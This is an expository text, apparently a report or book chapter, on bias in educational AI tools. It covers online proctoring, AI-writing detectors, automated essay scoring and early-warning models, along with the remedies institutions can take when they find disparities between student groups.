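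By October 2023 the university had rebutted the suspicion of discrimination. The Institute now accepted that Pocornie had not experienced more problems than other students. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reported that the Institute attributed one slow verification and a restart to causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. The two decisions are consistent, because research on faces in general was enough to raise the suspicion but did not outweigh data on Pocornie's own exams.

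Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) adds that the Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software in advance. The university had relied on what Proctorio told it while under pressure from the pandemic. The Institute was more lenient than the English court in *Bridges*, which expected the police to check for themselves. A university that buys proctoring software in 2026 cannot cite the pandemic as a reason for not testing it.

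Pocornie did win on one point, the university's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), mentions only a lack of "sufficient care". The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams. It has not given them up altogether, since its undated *FAQ on Online Proctoring* explains how to use ProctorExam.

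### Missing logs and the burden of proof

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objects in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that one of the university's own professors wrote the statistical report. The group had analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. It also regrets that the Institute looked at Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining the software. The Institute said that its ruling did not exclude discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations.

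Judging cases one student at a time can miss a group effect. Suppose a webcam check fails 5% of light-skinned students and 15% of dark-skinned students. Of every 15 dark-skinned students who fail, about 10 would have passed if the software had worked as well for them as for light-skinned students. But each of the 15 failures may also have an ordinary explanation, such as glasses or a dim room, so all 15 students could lose their cases. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* points out that face detection depends on lighting for everyone, but the software can need more light to detect one student's face than another's.

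Proctorio also says that Pocornie entered each of her 15 exams within a minute, apart from one two-minute delay caused by her glasses. Login times are an incomplete measure of the burden, because they leave out restarts during the exam and because a student who has learned to put a lamp in front of her face will log in quickly. Proctorio infers that she passed the check within two attempts in all but one exam, because a failed check automatically opens a support chat and only one exam had a transcript. That inference holds only if the chat always opened and Proctorio kept every transcript.

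Van Schadewijk (2024), in *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, explains how the same burden of proof works in employment cases. One disadvantaged person is normally not enough to create a presumption of discrimination, but several victims may be enough, as may an employer's refusal to explain its system. The employer then only has to raise serious doubt about the presumption. If the claim rests on individual victims, the employer can point to people from the same group who had no problem. An employer that kept no documentation will struggle to respond.

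Poor records therefore hurt the institution, as they did the university at the interim stage, but they can also hurt the student. Wageningen University's *Retention period remote proctoring* states that the proctoring company normally deletes recordings after three months, though the university can keep them longer for an appeal. On that schedule, the recordings would be gone by the time a complaint had waited seven months. A university could keep a small table of each student's failed checks, login time and restarts after the video is deleted. It could also let an analyst both sides trust compare the groups, so that the party defending the software does not choose the statistics.

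*From data subjects to data suspects*, a survey of European decisions on online proctoring, finds that courts and authorities judged the tools differently depending on their features. It concludes that data protection and discrimination law had mostly helped against the most intrusive uses, but that collective enforcement remained a problem. The Dutch Institute has since asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, how well fairness measures detect discrimination and whether they fit the law. The short answer, according to the title of Cursor's article, is that *fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*.

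### Flags by skin tone, race and sex

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) reports the kind of group comparison missing from Pocornie's case. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville, in the United States, examined their university's proctoring software output for about 357 students, using one exam from each of four courses. They classified each student's skin tone from a photograph and used self-reported race and sex.

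The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for instructor review. It flagged men and women at similar rates overall, but women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than dark-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex. A comparison by sex alone would have hidden this difference.

The sample is small for such a detailed comparison. Even with only three categories of skin tone, splitting 357 students by skin tone and sex would leave an average of about 60 in each group. The study also compares all flags, not just wrong ones, so by itself it does not give a false-positive rate. Still, the software can flag a student because it cannot find their face, which has nothing to do with cheating, and earlier research on face detection makes this explanation plausible. A university with a different product would need to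 repeat the comparison, using little more than the flags and its existing student records.

### AI-writing detectors and non-native English

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of N words (strictly, tokens), where the model gives each word a probability pᵢ based on the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

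Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, perplexity is 10. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a detector may treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language may also use common words because they know fewer rare ones, which could lead the detector to flag their work.

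*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 human-written essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false-positive rate of 61.22% on the TOEFL essays, or 390 wrong verdicts out of 637. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were wrongly flagged as AI-written by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

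Besides having different first languages, the two groups of writers answered different questions, and the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing the wording of the same essays. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, which suggests that a student could lower her risk of being flagged by having ChatGPT edit her work. They flagged more of the American schoolchildren's essays after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary.

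### Newer studies and the makers' replies

The 61% figure describes detectors from early 2023 and can't be taken as the error rate of a current product. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, replied that its false-positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

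Turnitin's reply is relevant to any teacher who checks short answers. For longer texts, its value depends on how many essays were tested. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays from one group and 2% from another, a company would need to test about 2,300 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a few hundred from each, it would probably find no significant difference, even though one group faced twice the risk.

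*Different Time, Different Language* (2026), a Czech study, contradicts Liang and colleagues more directly. It found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than essays by native speakers, the opposite of the English pattern. Its findings also differed considerably from those of the 2023 paper on whether detectors are biased against non-native writers and whether they can work without relying on perplexity. One possible explanation is that Czech has many word endings, and learners' mistakes in them make the text harder for a model to predict. The study is good evidence that the bias is not universal, but it does not show that English detectors are unbiased.

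*Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that several studies have found higher false-positive rates for non-native writers of English, but that subject matter, academic discipline or personal habits could explain some of the gap. It compares each academic text before and after language editing, keeping the author and content the same. This isolates the effect of polished English better than comparing different writers does. The comparison cannot show how many honest students a university would accuse, because that also depends on the detector's cut-off and how staff respond to a flag.

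Autistic writers, like non-native writers, may be at risk of having people and detectors mistake their work for AI writing. The concern about autistic writers rested on anecdotes until the 2026 study of autistic writing. The study also describes how hard it is for any student to dispute a detector's verdict, because the detector returns only that verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the passage the student supposedly copied. Staff may also misread a score of 90% as a 90% chance that the student cheated.

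### Wrongful accusations in one school

Suppose 1,000 students, 200 of them non-native speakers, write essays without AI. The detector leads to false accusations against 2% of the native speakers and 6% of the non-native speakers.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest writers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| False-accusation rate | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Students wrongly accused | 16 | 12 | 28 |

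Non-native speakers are a fifth of the writers but 43% of those wrongly accused, and each faces three times a native speaker's risk. Because native speakers still make up most of the wrongly accused, someone who looked only at the list of cases might think the detector was harder on them. A vendor that reported only the overall rate could truthfully advertise an error rate below 3%.

A student's risk of being falsely accused grows with each essay. If errors were independent, ten essays would carry an 18% chance of at least one false accusation at the lower rate and a 46% chance at the higher rate. But a student's style changes little between essays, so the errors will probably fall repeatedly on fewer students. That is worse for those students, because a second flag looks like confirmation of the first when it may only repeat the same mistake.

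### How testing bodies compare machine and human scores

Automated scoring has a longer history of fairness checks, most of which compare a machine's marks with those of human markers. The standardised mean difference is a common one. For each group of students:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the scores

If human markers give a group an average score of 3.5, the machine gives it 3.3 and the standard deviation is 1, the standardised mean difference (SMD) is −0.2. ETS, the American organisation that runs TOEFL, has used an SMD of 0.10 in either direction as the level at which a group's result needs attention.

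An average can hide errors that cancel out. If a machine gives half of a group's essays a mark too many and the other half a mark too few, the SMD is zero. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) therefore uses three measures, each based on how much of the variation in a machine's errors the student's group explains:

- overall score accuracy, which compares the squared errors, (human − machine)²;
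- overall score difference, which compares the errors with their plus or minus signs;
- conditional score difference, which compares the errors of students whose essays deserve the same score.

The third measure can help explain the result of an ETS study of 13,000 essays, described in The Hechinger Report. An AI model marked everyone differently from human markers but took more points from Asian American students. They were the strongest writers in the sample and still had the highest scores after the penalty. The AI gave far fewer perfect scores than humans did, and the reporter wondered whether the penalty was connected to high achievement.

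A scoring machine can create score differences between groups even if it treats all essays of the same quality alike. For example, if it moves every score 30% of the way towards 3.5, a group that averages 4.5 with human markers will lose 0.3 points and get 4.2, while a group that averages 2.5 will gain 0.3 and get 2.8. The conditional measure, which compares essays of the same quality, would find no difference between these groups. If Asian American writers still got lower machine scores than other writers of equally good essays, the machine would be reacting to something other than essay quality.

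Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks whether students of similar ability from different groups get different scores on one part of a test. An analyst could match native and non-native speakers by their scores on a separate reading section, then compare the scores the machine gave their essays.

| Reading score | Native speakers' essays | Non-native speakers' essays | Difference | Share of non-native speakers |
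|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Medium | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 30% |
| High | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 | 20% |

The average difference, weighted by the last column, is −0.27. Some non-native speakers may read English better than they write it, so this difference alone does not show that the machine is unfair. The analyst should repeat the calculation with human marks. If the difference is then only −0.05, the machine has probably added most of the gap. If it is still −0.27, the machine and human marks show the same gap, and either both are fair or both are biased. The matching test can also be biased, in which case the method compares students who are not alike.

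### Language models as essay markers

The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* compares ChatGPT's marks with human marks by race and ethnicity. The essays come from a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American students, which human markers scored from 1 to 6. To reduce the chance that ChatGPT had already seen the scores, the researchers used essays left out of the public dataset. The human markers had received anti-bias training but still gave Asian and Pacific Islander students slightly higher scores than Black students.

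ChatGPT reproduced that gap, as Knox notes in her argument for bias tests. According to a more sceptical account published by the National Education Policy Center, the study found that most of the differences lacked "practical significance", but made an exception for the gap between these two groups. The study does not establish why the gap exists. Unequal schooling may have produced real differences in the essays, or the markers may have undervalued some students' writing. ChatGPT's agreement with the markers is compatible with either explanation.

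*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found relatively little bias by race or age in nearly all the language models it compared. For two types of writing, commentaries and suggestions, error rates differed between groups by up to 5%, which the researchers consider mild. For race, the study compared Asian writers with non-Asian writers, so it could have missed a difference between, for example, Black and white students.

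*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used all 12,100 essays in a TOEFL collection covering 11 first languages. A fine-tuned open-weight model sorted the essays into three proficiency levels with good accuracy and did about equally well on all eight essay questions, none of which it had seen in training. But within every level, its scores were systematically higher or lower depending on the writer's first language.

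Some of this offset may be legitimate, because the three levels are broad. If most German speakers at the middle level were near its top and most Japanese speakers were near its bottom, a fair machine would also score the German speakers higher. Repeating the analysis with finer human scores would show how much of the offset remains.

### When the human markers are biased

All of these comparisons rely on human scores, which can themselves be biased. Suppose two groups write equally good essays that deserve an average score of 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1, but human markers take half a point off group B for its dialect.

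| | Group A | Group B | SMD for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 4.0 | 4.0 | |
| Human markers | 4.0 | 3.5 | |
| Machine that copies the markers | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Machine that gives the deserved score | 4.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 |

The biased machine passes perfectly, while the fair one exceeds the 0.10 limit five times over. A testing body that applied the limit mechanically would reject the fair machine or retrain it until it reproduced the human markers' bias. Closer agreement with those markers would make the scoring more biased.

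Auditors can check automated scores using evidence that does not depend on the original marks. Several trained markers could re-mark a sample of essays without seeing the writers' names, using a rubric that specifies whether dialect should count. The markers would still see the dialect, so the sample should include matched pairs that make the same argument in two dialects. Auditors can also introduce the same fault, such as a missing piece of evidence, into essays from each group and check that the machine deducts the same number of points.

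Auditors can also compare machine scores with students' later results. Suppose that among students with a machine score of 3, 60% of group A and 75% of group B pass their first college writing course. The machine's scores are probably too low for group B, assuming that the two groups took similar courses and had similar help. If the college's teachers also mark down group B's dialect, the difference in pass rates will shrink or disappear, and this check can miss the bias.

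Teacher review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Knox reports that Oklahoma does not allow an AI tool to be the primary basis for a grade, so the teacher makes the final decision. But a teacher who shares the original markers' bias will see nothing wrong with the machine's score, and one who sees the score first may simply accept it. Schools could have teachers mark a random sample of essays before seeing the machine's scores, and have someone else examine the disagreements by student group.

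## What to do when a disparity is found

Suppose a district's termly test shows that the reading tutor holds back 20% of the dialect-B speakers who are ready for a harder book, twice the share its specification allows. The vendor offers to adjust the tutor's decisions the same day. An adjustment made before anyone knows the cause may only move the errors to other children, so the district should work in this order:

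| Step | What the district does |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the gap | Checks the group records and has other listeners judge a sample again |
| 2. Limit the harm | Lets teachers decide who moves up |
| 3. Find the cause | Replays the same recordings through the old and new recognisers |
| 4. Choose a remedy | Has the vendor retrain the recogniser on more dialect-B speech |
| 5. Check every group | Repeats the whole test, including for children who had no problem before |
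| 6. Inform and compensate | Tells families and reassesses the children the tutor held back |
| 7. Record the decision | Publishes the figures, the reasons and the date of the next test |

The second step should not wait for the first if a delay could seriously harm learners.

### Check that the gap is real

Some gaps come from mistakes in the records, such as wrong dialect codes, and others come from chance. The definition of the outcome can also create or remove a gap. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, as adaptive tutors do. For data from the Open University, they had to decide which assessment scores counted as correct. With the official pass mark of 40, all four models ranked men's and women's answers with significantly different accuracy. The difference was not significant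 for any of the models with a threshold of 60, but it was for all four with a threshold of 70.

An institution should therefore choose its definition before it looks at the results, then report whether other reasonable definitions would change the findings. It should also account for the number of comparisons it makes. In the same data, age differences looked significant for all four models, but none remained significant after correcting for the study's 44 tests.

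### Limit the harm during the investigation

How quickly an institution should pause a tool depends on how the tool's errors affect learners and what would replace it. If a university finds that its proctoring software falsely flags some groups of students more often than others, it should immediately stop opening cheating cases based on those flags. This doesn't harm honest students, and the university can keep the recordings while it investigates.

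Pausing an early warning system can hurt the students it was meant to help. At the hypothetical college, a pause would end adviser calls to the 280 future dropouts the model correctly flags each year. The college could instead keep the flags and add another way to reach students the model misses, such as referrals from lecturers.

Pausing the system immediately is right when an error can cause a learner to lose a grade, money or a place, or when staff can easily make the decision themselves. If the gap appeared after an update, the vendor may be able to restore the previous version, provided that version passed the test.

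### Find the cause

The same gap can come from the data, the outcome the model predicts, the model itself, the cut-off or the staff. One way to locate the cause is to change one part at a time. Dang and colleagues did this with mathematics answers from Eedi, an online learning platform. The most accurate of their four models also had the largest gap between pupils from poorer families and other pupils. When the researchers removed the component that estimated the difficulty of each question, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared.

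The model's ABROCA was 0.023 overall but 0.122 in the worst of 195 topics. Small samples inflate the topic figures, so the worst one is probably an overestimate. Still, a vendor that knows which topics have the largest gaps can look for faulty questions there before rebuilding the whole model.

The investigation should include what happens after the prediction. In the earlier example of the college's advisers, the model worked equally well for both groups, but group B got less effective help, and no change to the model would improve that help.

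### What each remedy can and cannot fix

| Remedy | Can fix | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Errors caused by too few examples from a group | Bias in the recorded outcome |
| A different target | A model that predicts the wrong thing | A lack of help after the prediction |
| Retraining with a fairness method | Some differences in predictions | Missing information about a group |
| Changed thresholds | Too many or too few flags | Poor ranking of students within a group |
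| More support capacity | Missed students and weak help | False accusations |
| Human review | Errors a reviewer can recognise | Errors in cases no reviewer sees |
| Ending the use | Harm caused by the tool | Bias in whatever replaces it |

The natural way to fix the reading tutor is to train it on better data. Dutta identifies a common cause of poor performance for underrepresented groups as convenience sampling, which means training on whatever data are easiest to get. Collecting more recordings will take months, so teachers would have to make the decisions in the meantime.

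Changing what the model predicts helps when the recorded outcome groups students in different situations. An Ontario college studied by McConvey and colleagues counts students who transfer as unsuccessful, along with those who fail or withdraw for lack of money. An adviser would know better what to offer if a model predicted financial trouble separately.

Improving support can keep more students enrolled than improving predictions. In group B, the college's model flags 140 of 200 future dropouts, and advisers keep 35 of them enrolled. If the model flagged 160, the same quality of help would keep 5 more students. If help in group B became as effective as in group A, it would keep 35 more without any change to the model.

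A trial at eleven institutions gives some support for investing in people, though only Georgia State University showed significant benefits. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes how 520 students there received specially trained advisers, regular reviews of their degree plans and algorithmic alerts, while 517 received ordinary advising. After six years, the first group's graduation rate was 7% higher. The trial tested the whole package, so the gain cannot be credited to the advisers alone.

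### Retraining can move the errors

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) sorts technical corrections into those applied to the data before training, to the model during training, and to the model's predictions after training. A school that buys its software can usually apply only the last kind itself.

Reweighting is a popular correction to the data. It gives each student in the training data a weight:

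weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

In the college's data, 500 of 1,500 students belong to group B, 400 students drop out, and 200 of those dropouts are in group B. Each future dropout in group B gets a weight of (0.333 × 0.267) / 0.133, or 0.67, and each future dropout in group A gets 1.33. After weighting, both groups appear to have a dropout rate of 27%, although the real rates are 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The model therefore learns to underestimate the risk in group B.

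*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 3,000 simulated datasets, motivated by medical prediction. When a group made up 20% of the data and had a higher base rate than the majority (13.5% against 10%), reweighting increased the model's miss rate for that group's cases by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase, not from better detection in the other group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a vendor that reported only accuracy would not notice the additional missed cases.

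Dang and colleagues found that reweighting and adversarial training barely changed ABROCA in any model that stayed accurate. One adversarially trained model's ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but its AUC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.71. These results fit the simulations, because reweighting can raise or lower a whole group's scores without changing ABROCA.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

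McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections that a college can apply when it cannot change the vendor's model. They used the 168,550 student records to build their own model, which predicted at enrolment whether a student would complete a programme in the allowed time. Then, without changing the model, they applied the corrections to its predictions, one at a time, for three attributes (age, gender and residency). They measured the results on 42,138 records that they had not used to build the model or tune the corrections.

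The study counts "predicted to succeed" as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of students who did not complete whom the model did not flag. This rate appears below as the share of struggling students missed. The figures are for residency.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
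|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 942 | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Separate adjustment model for each group | 0 | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Relabelling of borderline cases | 1,141 | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
| Reversal of predictions with high "bias scores" | 76 | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Replacement of predictions that depend on group | 706 | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
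| Separate cut-offs to equalise flag rates | 15,485 | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

The replacement method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, whom the model already rated as more likely to succeed. The researchers' version treats the smaller group as disadvantaged and changes its members' predictions to "predicted to succeed". This took the 706 students off the advisers' list, even though, judging from the published rates, roughly 570 of them were struggling. The same 706-student error occurred in all 20 repeat runs. The method changed 86 predictions when applied to age and none when applied to gender.

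The relabelling method also chose the disadvantaged group by size. When the researchers instead treated the group with the higher flag rate as disadvantaged, the difference in flag rates fell from 16 percentage points to 9. The model then missed 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of struggling international students. It missed about 500 more domestic students and 280 fewer international ones, so more struggling students went without a flag overall even though the gap narrowed. The replacement method changed nothing when the researchers made the same choice of group.

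Both methods assume that a prediction of success benefits the student. That makes sense when being flagged as likely to fail brings suspicion, but when a flag brings help, a struggling student who is predicted to succeed misses out on it. A college needs to tell its analysts which prediction benefits the student before they apply this kind of correction.

A dashboard that tracks only the gap between groups can mislead, as the gender results show. The method based on bias scores nearly eliminated the difference in how often the model wrongly flagged successful men and women, but it did so by flagging far fewer students of either sex. As a result, the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. When the researchers applied the same strict limit to differences by residency, the method flagged every student until they relaxed the limit.

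Separate cut-offs for domestic and international students produced similar flag rates, and about half of all students were flagged. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The method missed far fewer struggling students, but it also flagged 37% of successful domestic students and 50% of successful international ones. The researchers had chosen to flag half of students, and a 20% target would have produced a much shorter list. The result shows the risk of ignoring advisers' capacity when setting the target, but it doesn't prove that equal flag rates always overwhelm advisers.

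The study has limits besides its single college and simulated restrictions. The researchers could not check whether their model's predictions matched those of the college's real system. They also adapted several corrections, so some that failed might have worked in their original form. They had no data on race or disability, and no record of who had received help. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the error of assuming that a small group is disadvantaged could occur at any college.

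McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that give colleges the right to have the model retrained and to receive remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit. They also suggest student boards with authority over fairness criteria. Such a board could have asked why a correction for international students left more struggling students in that group without help.

### Removing a gap from a learner model

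A tutor's model may predict that poorer pupils will answer fewer questions correctly. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, asked what happens when a developer removes that difference from the predictions. They give a formula for the smallest possible increase in the average squared error of the best predictor:

minimum extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the pupils, Δ is the gap between the groups that the best model predicts, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the pupils' learning records explain. Suppose a quarter of pupils are poor, the predicted gap is 5 percentage points and R² is 2%. The minimum is then 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.05² / 0.02, or about 0.023. If the gap were halved instead of removed, the minimum would be only a quarter as large.

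The researchers measured the effect on three educational datasets. In the Eedi data, pupils eligible for extra school funding because of financial disadvantage answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than others. A neural network trained without eligibility data predicted a gap of 4.8 points. The researchers then trained a second model to estimate eligibility from the same inputs and used its estimates to adjust the network's predictions.

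This removed nearly all of the predicted gap but raised the average squared error by 0.021 and reduced the AUC from 0.72 to 0.64. Erasing group information inside the network reduced predictive performance less but left 61% of the predicted gap. The network also used the topic of the next question, and the two groups encountered different topics.

The corrected model's extra errors come from overestimating pupils who are behind, so a tutor may give them less help, choose exercises that are too hard and stop their practice too early. Hounzinhin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep predictions accurate for each group and address fairness in decisions about help.

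They explored such decisions in a simulated tutor. In their simplified model of a single step, moving a fixed amount of help between groups could not narrow the predicted gap without lowering one group's predicted knowledge. With 9–14% more help and a rule that neither group's average could fall, the simulated tutor narrowed the knowledge gap by raising the average of the group that was behind. Simply giving that group extra help worked as well or better.

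This is good evidence that learning can be unequal even when predictions are equal, but the study used simulations rather than testing a tutor with real pupils. Its results also depend on assumptions about how help affects learning. A school could apply the basic idea without group labels by giving more help to every child with a low predicted score. If the predictions are accurate, more of that help will reach the group that is behind.

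### When a correction is justified

The argument for accurate predictions holds only if the records are right. In the earlier example of school fights, equal numbers of students fought in both groups, but staff recorded twice as many in one. A model that predicts equal rates would match those records less closely but be closer to the truth. Ionescu and colleagues make the same point about lending, where past decisions may reflect discrimination instead of an applicant's ability to repay. They add that reweighting may partly correct for under-recorded cases.

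Some corrections also reduce accuracy only slightly. In data from the Open University, Hounzinhin and colleagues found that removing the predicted gap by disability reduced accuracy about eight times as much as removing a similar gap by gender. The prediction depended much less on information connected with gender. A developer can estimate the loss of accuracy on one set of learners and check it on another before changing the tool.

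Lowering a shared cut-off is also faster, since a college can do it in a day, while collecting better data may take a year. The lower cut-off is a reasonable temporary measure if advisers can handle the extra calls. Separate cut-offs for each group may suit the errors better, but whether they are legal depends on the country and the characteristic.

Before choosing how to respond to a disparity, a school should find out whether the gap reflects different student needs, which call for help, or faulty records, which may justify a correction.

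### Why human review is not enough

People can add information that software lacks. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the Georgia State advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such information, including students' money troubles and personal circumstances. Their statistical test can identify interventions that might reflect expertise, but it can't prove that they do.

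Reviewers might also ignore the software's scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally accurate models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. A higher score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission. The officers' judgement protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but it also means that correcting the scores might do little to reduce unequal admissions.

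Human judgement can reduce a disparity or increase it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare screening in which staff reduced the gap between Black and white children to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges more often replaced the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In education, DUO's employees added more to the disparity in home checks than its formula did.

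Even good review of a system's flags can leave a disparity in place. Suppose proctoring software flags 50 honest students in one group and 100 in a second group of equal size. If reviewers clear 80% of these flags in both groups, 10 students in the first group and 20 in the second still face accusations. Review has prevented 120 accusations, but honest students in the second group are still twice as likely to be accused.

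Reviewers also cannot correct cases they never see, so an adviser who checks only flagged students will miss struggling students the model did not flag.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that effective oversight requires that reviewers know they may override the software, practise on cases where it is wrong, see its limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for disagreeing with it. A school can test these conditions by adding known errors to the review queue, including some students the software wrongly failed to flag, and comparing how often reviewers catch the errors in each group.

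Such tests need cases with a known answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that without a known answer, it is hard to establish whether the software unduly influenced a reviewer. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" is therefore hard to enforce unless the school also checks the quality of those decisions.

### When to withdraw a tool

A pause should have a deadline, or it may become an indefinite wait for a repair. A school should withdraw the tool if:

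- the vendor misses the deadline, or the repaired version fails the test again;
- the tool would be unfit for its purpose even with equal error rates;
- a simpler method serves learners about as well with less harm;
- the tool can seriously harm learners and the school cannot get the data to check it.

The school must then test the replacement. If teachers rather than the tutor choose the next book, trained listeners should check whether the teachers also hold back more dialect-B readers.

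### Check the repair and put things right for learners

Before the repaired tutor returns to full use, the district should run the old and new versions on the same fresh recordings and count the children whose result changes. For every group, the new version must meet both limits in the specification, one on children held back and one on misread words caught. A trial in a few schools can then show whether the improvement lasts in ordinary classrooms.

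The district should be able to use its logs to identify the children the old version held back. Their families need to know what went wrong, which decisions it affected and how to ask for a review. Teachers should reassess the children and offer extra reading time to those who missed practice at the right level. The offer should include dialect-A speakers whom the recogniser misheard, because they were harmed in the same way.

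The remedy is different for other tools. A university that relied on a faulty detector should reopen the cases, correct students' records and tell anyone who received the original findings. A college whose model missed struggling students can contact those who left and offer them a way to return. If a tool cost students money, the main remedy may be repayment, as it was for DUO.

The final record should give the size of the gap, the number of learners affected, the evidence for the cause, and the remedies the district rejected. It should name the person who made the decision and include the results for every group before and after the repair. It should also give a date for the next test and a result that would reopen the case, such as another breach of the 10% limit.
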